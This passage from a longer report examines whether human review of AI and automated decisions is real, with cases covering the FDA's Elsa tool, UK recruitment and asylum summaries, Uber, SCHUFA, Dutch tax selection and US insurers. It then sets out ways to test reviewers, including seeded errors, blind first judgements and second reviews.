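The FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, in June 2025. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists its original tasks, which included summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing plans for clinical trials and identifying high-priority sites for inspection. In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to agentic AI, which can plan and carry out work in several steps. The agency said staff could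 use it to review products before they go on sale and for "review validation", among other tasks. It did not explain whether validation means AI checking a human's review or another AI's work.

Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources and systems. Staff previously had to bring documents to Elsa, but they can now ask it to search across the agency's data, build charts and produce documents. Since November 2026 the FDA has called these tools "super intelligence". An executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so the new name doesn't indicate a more powerful system.

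Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a law firm's account, quotes the FDA's sweeping assurance that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Officials call the approach "human in the lead" and say that AI does not make regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule it out in future.

Verifying everything is a very demanding standard. Suppose a reviewer of a new implant asks Elsa for all earlier reports of a particular fault, and Elsa finds 40 of the 43. The reviewer can open those 40 and check Elsa's summary against them, but would have to search again by another method to find the missing three. Experts can check a calculation if they can see the code and data, but they can't follow a language model's reasons for including one report and leaving out another.

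Wagner writes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that reports in July 2025 indicated Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accepted that Elsa could invent things, as other language models can, but stressed that staff did not have to use it and that it would improve. The reports concern the first version, and the agency has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so they are weak evidence of how often the current version makes mistakes. Athni also mentions complaints that Elsa misrepresented research. This kind of error is more worrying because a reviewer can catch an invented study by looking up the reference, but has to read a real study to notice that it was misrepresented.

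### Six-minute tasks and fewer reviewers

Wagner reports the agency's claim that tasks that used to take reviewers two to three days now take six minutes, which is 160 to 240 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. The claim may well be true of producing a first result, especially if staff previously had to search dozens of separate systems. It is much less plausible if the six minutes include an expert's check of every input and every step of the analysis.

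Checking could take far longer than six minutes and still be worthwhile. If a reviewer spent four hours checking a result that once took two days to prepare, the agency would save almost three-quarters of the time. But a manager who expected to save the whole two days would leave no time for checking. The public claim doesn't separate the minutes Elsa takes from the hours a careful expert needs afterwards, and whether the human review is real depends heavily on those hours.

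The agency also has fewer people to do the checking. Athni reports that its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency was still short of staff after the mass departures of 2025. Several people responsible for its AI plans have also left, including the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and Makary (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The same article quotes a specialist who found it unclear who now governs AI across the agency.

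None of this proves that reviewers approve Elsa's work without reading it. Staff shortages can be a good reason to use AI, if it takes over searching and leaves experts more time to think. But the Polish clerks had little time and hardly ever disagreed with their tool, so an agency that cuts staff while speeding up the work should expect people to ask how it checks the AI's work.

Reviewers' skills are a longer-term concern. Athni warns that reviewers who rely on AI for synthesis and analysis may engage less with the original evidence and become worse at noticing errors. Many of the Allegheny staff had the advantage of having done the job without a tool. The FDA still has experienced reviewers, but it will have to train new ones in an office where the AI does the first reading.

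Makary and other officials also emphasised that AI use was optional. In December 2025 the agency said that more than 70% of staff had chosen to use Elsa. That choice may become less meaningful, because Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer at the time, said Elsa would soon be the main way to access the agency's systems and data. A reviewer who avoids AI summaries may still depend on Elsa's search to find the documents.

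### What the FDA has disclosed about its checks

The public can find out when the FDA launched each version of its AI tools, what tasks it supports, roughly how many employees use it and what principle the agency says it follows. The agency has also said that its models do not train on data that companies submit. This information does not show how a particular expert checked a particular result.

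Neither the December announcement nor the published accounts of Elsa 4.0 describe how reviewers record their verification, including whether a review file marks AI-drafted text, identifies the model version or lists the sources the expert opened. They also don't report how many errors experts found or how many outputs they rejected. The FDA may keep some of these records internally, but until it describes them, outsiders must rely on its statement that experts verify everything.

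The model version, for example, can change during a review. Wagner says the underlying model changed in March 2026, so a review that ran from January to May could contain work from both models. If someone later found that one model tended to overlook a certain side effect, the agency would need to know which reviews had relied on that model.

Inspections raise the same problem less visibly. At a conference in 2026, Makary said AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. Human inspectors still visit and write the report, but if a factory is wrongly classed as low-risk, they may make a shorter visit and miss a fault that a longer one would have revealed. As with the licensing authority's triage, the agency would learn about these mistakes only if it also gave full inspections to a random sample of the low-risk group.

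Wagner expects companies that learn of AI's role in an unfavourable decision to raise it in appeals and formal disputes. A company would first have to find out that AI was involved, and then show that it affected the result. If the review file contains only the expert's signature and conclusions, the company can't tell whether the expert read the trial data or a six-minute summary of them.

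## Cases in which human review was examined and found wanting

Outsiders usually have to take an organisation's word that a person decides. Occasionally a regulator, court or journalist examines how the organisation makes its decisions. The available evidence varies in weight. A court ruling settles the point between the parties, while an organisation may appeal a regulator's fine. A legal opinion is only an argument, usually written for a client, and an allegation in a lawsuit may be false.

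### Job applicants marked red, amber and green

The employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry, published in March 2026, could plausibly claim that people made their decisions. Software gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written answers and skills tests. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose who went through to the next stage.

The ICO also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers at all. Employers couldn't consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

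In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's colour rating (red, amber or green) and answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager could have read the answers and was the one who clicked "reject".

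Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the software marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager studies all the green candidates and 60 of the amber ones, then invites 20 green candidates to interview. Only 160 people have had a real review. If green counts as a recommendation to interview, the manager has rejected 80 recommended candidates, an override rate of 8% across all applicants. That rate looks healthy, even though no override helped a red candidate.

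The employer has therefore made human decisions about 160 candidates for the vacancy but owes the other 840 the legal safeguards for automated decisions. It may not know which candidates are in which group, because that depends on where the manager stopped reading.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, profile and answers and can also consult CVs, which counts as meaningful involvement. Reviewing 1,000 candidates this way would take 83 hours at five minutes each, and the ICO accepts that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour. For a popular vacancy, open automation with safeguards may be more realistic than meaningful human involvement, the other lawful option. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

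The ICO responded to its findings by setting expectations for employers and software developers. No court has tested its view of the red candidates, but the reasoning seems sound. Reviewers paid the least attention to these candidates, who had the most to gain from a reviewer who might disagree with the software.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case against Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or for customer ratings that were too low. The authority found that persistently low ratings could also lead to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber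 while their accounts were closed.

Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the suspected frauds included unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A driver might be able to explain either one, for example by pointing out that a closed bridge had forced a detour.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It announced the fine in August 2026, and its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to the trade publication PPC Land. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover; the legal maximum is 4%.

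Uber disputes the decision. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that it now has human reviews and an appeal process for drivers. It also told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The second statement is a journalist's paraphrase, so Uber may not have contradicted itself.

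Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. By that count, the fine is about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one ground for deactivation in one of the five years, and it excludes all temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. Uber has appealed, and as of October no court had issued a final decision.

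Even if the fine is upheld, it won't settle how much human review is enough. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". It did not have to decide whether a junior employee looking at each case for 30 seconds would have been enough.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had never had a personal conversation with them.

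For a company that already has reviewers, the 2023 ruling is more useful than the much more famous fine. It means the company needs evidence of what its reviewers knew and did in the driver's case, because pointing to a review team is not enough.

### SCHUFA's credit scores

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

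The German court hearing the dispute said that when a consumer applied for a loan, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that, in those circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law's protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the bureau, which could, would have no duty to.

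The ruling is the most authoritative of these cases because it binds courts throughout the EU. UK courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70 after reading their bank statements may not. The court also did not make the answer depend on the score's accuracy, so a score that a lender follows almost every time would still count as the decision, even if the score is excellent and the lender has good reason to follow it.

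PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### Selecting Dutch tax returns for a closer look

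The SCHUFA ruling soon affected governments too. In 2024 the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the country's data protection authority whether the tax office needed new legislation for the software that selects returns for manual checks. The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied with legal advice, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It did not investigate the facts or find that the tax office had broken any rules.

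It relied on SCHUFA to define "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Selecting a return for a manual check and not selecting one are therefore both decisions. If the software flags 1,000 of 100,000 returns as risky, it has also profiled the other 99,000 by classing them as low-risk. The ban on automated decisions applies only if the consequences are legal or significant.

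The authority considered three situations. In the first, the software does not select the return, and the tax office automatically issues an assessment based on what the taxpayer declared and other facts it already holds. The assessment has legal effect, but its amount does not depend on the risk profile. Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that are not based on profiling, and general administrative law gives taxpayers enough protection in this case.

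In the second case, the software selects a tax return and an official checks it. A selection rule might be based on the assumption that first-time home owners often make mistakes, and the official has to find out whether this home owner did. The authority accepts this as meaningful human involvement, provided the official knows precisely how the selection rule works.

That condition is demanding. If an agency kept its fraud rules from front-line staff to prevent leaks, then on the authority's reasoning those staff could not provide the human involvement the law requires, however carefully they read the return. They would know that the computer had flagged it but not why, so they couldn't tell whether the flag was justified.

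The third situation concerns the effects of selection itself. Having to answer a few questions or wait longer for an assessment is not normally significant, but being selected year after year can be, as can having a risk label automatically passed to other agencies. The authority adds that if the computer in effect decides who receives a home visit, and the official doesn't know how the rule works, the visit results from an automated decision and needs a specific legal basis.

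The advice therefore allows software to decide whose file an official opens, as long as nothing significant happens to the person until the official has made a real assessment. The licensing authority's system works differently, because officers sign high-confidence refusals in batches. The Dutch tax office's automatic assessments normally give taxpayers the result they declared, whereas an automatic refusal denies applicants the licence they asked for.

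### Summaries of asylum interviews

The most contested British case involves two tools the Home Office uses in deciding asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches and summarises the department's policy information on claimants' home countries. Neither recommends an outcome. The Home Office piloted both between May and December 2024, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Caseworkers have used the search tool nationally since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

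Home Office minister Norris (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the summary tool is only an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. He said they must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted.

Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the Home Office's use of AI tools in asylum decisions, commissioned a legal opinion that examined this claim, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* identifies the barristers who wrote it as Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They worked from public information and concluded that aspects of the tools' use were likely to be unlawful. No court has ruled on the question.

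In the pilot, the summary tool saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. The barristers' main argument is that it is hard to see how caseworkers could save time if they still had to read all the source material to check the summary. They therefore suspect that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to read it all.

This is a good argument, because transcripts can exceed 50 pages, which would take most people well over 23 minutes to read. But it is not proof, because a caseworker could read the whole transcript and still save 23 minutes by not having to write notes or search for a passage again. The Home Office could largely settle the question by publishing records of how often caseworkers opened the transcript and for how long.

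More troubling, about 9% of the pilot's interview summaries were inaccurate, and the summaries did not cite the parts of the transcript they drew on. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. If the summary left out a threat that the claimant mentioned on page 37, nothing would prompt the caseworker to look for it. The barristers suggest using an index instead, which would list, for instance, the paragraphs that describe torture. An index can omit things too, but a caseworker using it would read the claimant's own words.

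The Home Office reported that the tools had no effect on the quality of decisions. According to the barristers, it seems to have tested whether caseworkers with and without the tools reached the same outcomes in similar proportions. Similar proportions can hide errors that cancel out. If caseworkers without the tools grant 50 of 100 claims, and those with them wrongly refuse five people and wrongly accept five others, both groups still grant 50.

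Open Rights Group's barristers describe several ways a claimant might challenge a decision. A caseworker who relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence would have failed to consider that evidence, and a false summary could lead to a decision based on an error of fact. The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the output. English law is unusually strict about evidence in asylum cases, where decision-makers must give weight to everything that could bear on the claim. Reading only a summary would therefore be harder to defend there than in most routine decisions.

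Campaigners and the minister disagree about what caseworkers must do. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, states that caseworkers are not required to check the tools' output against the original material. Norris says they must read all the evidence. Both could be true, since caseworkers could be required to read the transcript without having to compare the summary with it. But if a caseworker reads the summary first and then skims the transcript, the summary may determine what they notice.

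More evidence appeared in October 2026, after the national rollout. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July and found higher error rates than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%. The checkers may have applied a different standard from the pilot's, so the summaries have not necessarily become worse. Even so, the failure rate is high enough that reviewers need to read the transcript.

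Claimants can't easily make up for a weak check. Illingworth points out that they can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. The applicant in the earlier licensing example at least knew about the conviction and the appeal judgment, but an asylum claimant who is refused may not know that a summary exists.

In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and says the department has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an investigation.

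### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and they generally say that a doctor makes that judgement. The best-known challenges to this claim come from journalists and patients, and the courts have not decided whether the challenges are right.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the test or procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial, often in a batch. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

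Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it covered relatively cheap procedures that patients had already received. The patients did face a bill rather than a lack of treatment, and a rule that matches billing codes may leave little for a doctor to judge. But the list could be wrong for a particular patient. One man in ProPublica's report spent months appealing against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test before an outside reviewer decided in his favour. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on his claim could not have known why he needed the test.

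Patients sued Cigna in California, arguing, among other things, that their plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue.

The allegations against UnitedHealth mainly concern pressure on staff to follow an algorithm's predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For stays that average 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so staff who had to meet that target had little room to depart from the prediction.

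UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff to plan care and that doctors make coverage decisions under the government's criteria. Patients' families sued in Minnesota, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed two based on contract to go ahead. The ruling doesn't confirm the families' facts, because the judge assumes at that stage that they are true. The families rely on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If they win, "humans decide" will have been an enforceable promise to customers.

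In the lawsuit's most quoted claim, the families allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate is probably lower. Still, 18 reversals out of 20 would suggest that the original reviewers missed errors that someone else could find.

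Several states have responded with laws that require a clinician to decide:

- Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and their individual circumstances.
- Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, a medical director must personally review such denials, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.
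- Texas has gone further since September 2025. It prohibits the use of an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

California's and Arizona's laws describe a real review quite well, but neither sets a minimum time per case. An insurer's doctors could still sign denials in bulk and claim to have considered each patient, and a regulator would need internal records to disprove that claim. The Texas rule looks easier to enforce, though insurers will probably argue about when a denial counts as "partly" made by a prediction that informed the doctor.

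State insurance laws also generally don't cover Medicare Advantage, the privately run federal plans at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, or employers' self-funded plans. In 2024, the federal government told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but that they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

### The facts that counted against organisations

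| Case | Type of evidence | Main fact against the organisation | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK recruiters | Regulator's findings | Managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates | No court has tested the findings |
| Uber, 2026 | Regulator's fine | Nobody reviewed deactivations before they took effect | Under appeal |
| Uber, 2023 | Court ruling | Uber couldn't show that its reviewers were competent or had spoken to drivers | Appeal court overturned the lower court |
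| SCHUFA | Court ruling on EU law | Lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores | Binding in the EU |
| Dutch tax selection | Regulator's advice | None found, but officials must know how the selection rule works | The authority investigated no facts |
| UK asylum tools | Legal opinion and campaigners' research | Inaccurate summaries with no references to the transcript | No ruling, and no confirmed inspection |
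| Cigna | Journalism and a lawsuit | An average of 1.2 seconds per denial | Some claims allowed to continue in March 2025 |
| UnitedHealth | Journalism and a lawsuit | Targets that tied staff to the prediction | Two contract claims allowed to continue in February 2025 |

Organisations did worst when they could describe a review but not produce evidence of it. The recruiters had trained their managers to look at every score, and Uber had a team in Kraków, but neither fact showed what anyone had done in a particular case. The Home Office is in a similar position. The minister has stated what caseworkers must read, but the department has not published evidence that they read it.

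How often people followed the system was decisive only in SCHUFA, where the lenders' near-automatic refusals made the score the real decision. The recruitment inquiry and the 2023 Uber ruling depended on whether reviewers had looked at the people who lost out, knew enough to disagree and had heard the other side. An override log that recorded only names, clicks and totals would not have shown this.

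None of the regulators or courts had to show that the decisions were wrong. The candidates marked red may all have been unsuitable, and some of Uber's drivers may well have cheated their passengers. Under data protection law, it was enough that nobody had properly considered their cases. An organisation therefore can't defend a weak review just by proving that its software is accurate, although accurate software would reduce the harm.

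## How to test whether a review is strong enough

An organisation can test its reviewers without waiting for a regulator or a lawsuit to reveal what they do, but it first has to decide what the review should achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards: a person can take over when the system fails, can also notice wrong outputs, or does better with the system than either would alone. An authority that presents its officers as a safeguard against the AI's errors is claiming at least that they notice wrong outputs.

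### Planting wrong recommendations

The ICO's audit toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option to consider, which carries less weight than the toolkit's expectations. It describes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is ambiguous, but read literally, this tests whether a reviewer who has already disagreed will back down. The more common test is to plant a wrong recommendation and see whether the reviewer disagrees with it.

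At the licensing authority, a small team outside the licensing office would run this test. It would take closed applications on which experienced officers, with plenty of time, had agreed on the right answer. The team would change the names, reverse the recommendations and put the files in the normal queue. It would then count how many of these seeded errors the reviewing officers caught.

Suppose the officers catch all 60 errors. If they missed one error in 20 on average, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The authority can therefore be 95% confident that officers miss fewer than about 5% of errors like these. This is the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 4.9% for 60 tests. The paper uses this limit to decide when AI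 drafts no longer need checking, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

To show a miss rate below 1%, the authority would need officers to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row. If they caught 48 of 60, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 68% and 88%. These results describe the office as a whole, not individual officers. If ten officers receive six seeded errors each, an officer who catches all six could still be missing almost 40% of such errors.

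An officer who overrides every recommendation would also catch all 60. The team therefore needs to include some test files with correct recommendations and count how many the officer overrides. Even a low rate of these false overrides matters, because correct recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, officers who catch every error but also override 6% of the correct recommendations would remove 500 errors and introduce 570.

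### Making the tests realistic

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has run a programme of this kind since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its quality staff submitted 973 test cases by the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

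Analysts spotted some tests from tiny clues, such as fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The handwriting on one form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts who spot a test receive a gift card, and those who guess wrongly pay a dollar. This scheme helps the laboratory learn how to improve its tests, but it also makes analysts more alert to them.

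Licensing officers would have their own clues that a case was a test, such as an applicant with no earlier emails. Once one officer noticed, the whole office might know within hours.

Airports have the same problem on a larger scale. Many countries require software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of these images from one European airport for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). They considered 34% unrealistic, because either the weapon didn't fit the image properly or no attacker would have put it there. If screeners learn to look for badly placed images, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons.

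How often seeded errors appear matters too, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A special test day with 60 errors among 200 files would therefore probably make officers look better than they are. The same 60 errors spread over a year's 10,000 applications would be barely noticeable. Houston aims for seeded cases to make up 5% of its caseload. The same share would give the authority 500 seeded errors, roughly doubling the number of errors officers see.

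Seeding on that scale could improve the review. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters on a screen. Adding test screens, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets. But the benefit depended on how often the test targets matched the real ones. Reading licence files is a very different task, but if the finding carries over, officers who practise on overlooked appeal judgments won't necessarily get better at noticing that one rival wrote all six complaints. And if the tests did improve the review, the authority couldn't assume that the catch rate would last after the tests stopped.

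### Protecting applicants and staff

The authority shouldn't plant errors in live applications if it can avoid it. If an officer missed the error and the safeguard failed, the ice-cream seller would lose a summer's income because of a staff test. Even if the team corrected the decision in time, the seller might have waited longer for it.

Invented applicants or closed files with new names avoid this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests replaying near misses, which for the authority would be past errors that somebody caught just in time. Software should still stop every test decision before it takes effect, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes for tests of people who approve the actions of AI agents. Houston similarly had to keep test fingerprints out of state and federal systems, so it entered staff members' prints under false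 names in a local database only and limited the tests to property and nonviolent crimes.

An officer can't phone an invented applicant, so someone on the test team has to answer as the seller. Otherwise, the test covers only errors that an officer can find in the file.

Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. If officers can be disciplined for one missed error, they will focus on spotting tests and will override the AI whenever they are unsure. The test team can also be wrong. In Houston, an analyst found methamphetamine in a test sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. The authority should recheck its own answer before concluding that an officer failed.

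### Recording a view before seeing the recommendation

Seeded errors show whether officers notice mistakes, but not how much ordinary recommendations influence them. To measure that, the authority can have officers read a random sample of files and record "grant" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears. They then see the recommendation and make the final decision.

Suppose officers do this for 400 files, and their first view differs from the recommendation in 40. After seeing the recommendation, they change their minds in 30 and keep their view in 10. The recommendation changed the outcome in 7.5% of the sample. In 360 files, the officers had reached the same result without it. For those 360 applicants, the authority has evidence of what the officer would have decided without the AI, which a signature can't provide.

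The AI's influence isn't necessarily harmful. If experts found that 18 of the 30 changes replaced a wrong decision with a right one and 12 did the reverse, the AI would have improved the results slightly. The authority should worry much more if most of the changes made decisions worse, as they did for the pathologists in the earlier experiment.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, explains why a reviewer may defer to an algorithm. For example, an assessor interviews a job candidate and thinks they lack leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor starts to doubt their own impression because they can't explain it with the precision of a number. The impression would be harder to dismiss if the assessor had already written down what happened in the interview.

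Officers can defeat the test by entering "grant" for every file without reading it and then copying the recommendation. The log would show a great deal of influence, although the officers never made a first judgement. Asking officers for one fact from the file makes this harder. The authority also has to hide anything that reveals the recommendation, including the AI's summary and the name of the queue.

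Officers will probably take more care over files that require a first view, so the sample may not represent their normal work. The authority can check this by randomly assigning files to show the recommendation either before or after officers form their own view. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, predicts that reviewers share more of a system's mistakes when they see its answer first, and says that finding no difference between the two orders would refute this.

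### Second reviews of cases where officers agreed

When officers miss an AI error, they have agreed with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists auditing a sample of agreements as one remedy for rubber-stamping. The second reviewer who audits these cases must not see the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision and reasons.

In the running example, officers agreed with 9,700 recommendations, 300 of them wrong. If experts re-decided a random sample of 300 of the 9,700 files, they would find about nine errors. From that, the authority would estimate that officers had missed 290 errors in total, though the true number could plausibly be from 150 to 540. If officers correctly overrode 200 other recommendations, their estimated catch rate would be about 41%, with a plausible range of 27% to 56%.

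Sampling mainly refusals is more efficient. Suppose the system wrongly recommended 300 refusals and officers corrected 60 of them. The other 240 are among about 940 refusals that officers signed, so a sample of 100 would contain about 25 errors. A smaller sample of grants would still be needed to find people who should not have received a licence.

The Houston laboratory also tests second opinions. A firearms examiner who verifies a colleague's work can normally see the colleague's notes, but the laboratory hid them in 40 cases. In eight of these, the two examiners reached different conclusions, though they always agreed after discussing the evidence. Hundl and colleagues don't report how often examiners differ when they can see the notes, so the figures can't show how much hiding them helped. Still, one disagreement in five makes a second signature look like weak evidence when the second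 examiner has seen the first one's notes.

Second reviewers need more time than the first officer had. The approach in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is to establish the right answer with enough time and resources, then compare it with what reviewers catch under their real workload. The second reviewers should also phone some applicants, because experts who see only the file will also miss the rival kiosk.

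Even experts will disagree on a question such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". If two experts differ on 10% of files, the authority can't treat every disagreement between an officer and one expert as the officer's mistake. It could count an error only when both experts independently reject the officer's decision. A manager could still make the office look good by choosing easy files, so someone outside the office should draw the sample.

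The second reviews also help to check whether the seeded errors were realistic. Ghanem proposes dividing the officers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors seeded independently of the system. If officers miss 60% of the system's errors but only 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 6. Either the seeded errors were too easy to spot, or the officers tend to overlook the same things as the system. In both cases, the seeded test alone would have greatly overstated how many of the system's errors the officers catch.

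### Calculating the time for a proper reading

If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, an officer can review 21 cases in a seven-hour day. An officer who has to clear 200 in a day has about two minutes for each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as *V × L ≤ C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' available time.

Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how many more errors officers miss when they have less time. It assumes that a steady search finds an error after an average of κ minutes, so the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). If κ is five minutes, an officer finds 98% of errors in 20 minutes, 86% in ten and about a third in two. Real officers don't search this steadily, and they can't find facts that aren't in the file. But the model shows why cutting a review from 20 minutes to ten can do far less damage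 than cutting it from ten to two.

Research on patent examiners cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that when a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. The promoted examiners were presumably good at their jobs, so skill doesn't seem to have fully made up for the lost time.

To find out how long reviewing a licence application should take, the authority could observe experienced officers deciding files without the AI. If 7,000 renewals need five minutes each and 3,000 new applications need 20, the total is almost 1,600 hours a year, slightly more than one officer can work in 222 seven-hour days, not counting phone calls. The time allowed shouldn't depend on the AI's recommendation. If the authority allowed less time whenever the AI recommended a grant, the recommendation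 would determine which applicants received a proper review.

The average recorded time can hide rushed reviews. If half the files take 19 minutes and half take one, the average is ten minutes, which looks adequate. The authority should report what share of refusals took less time than anyone would need to read the file.

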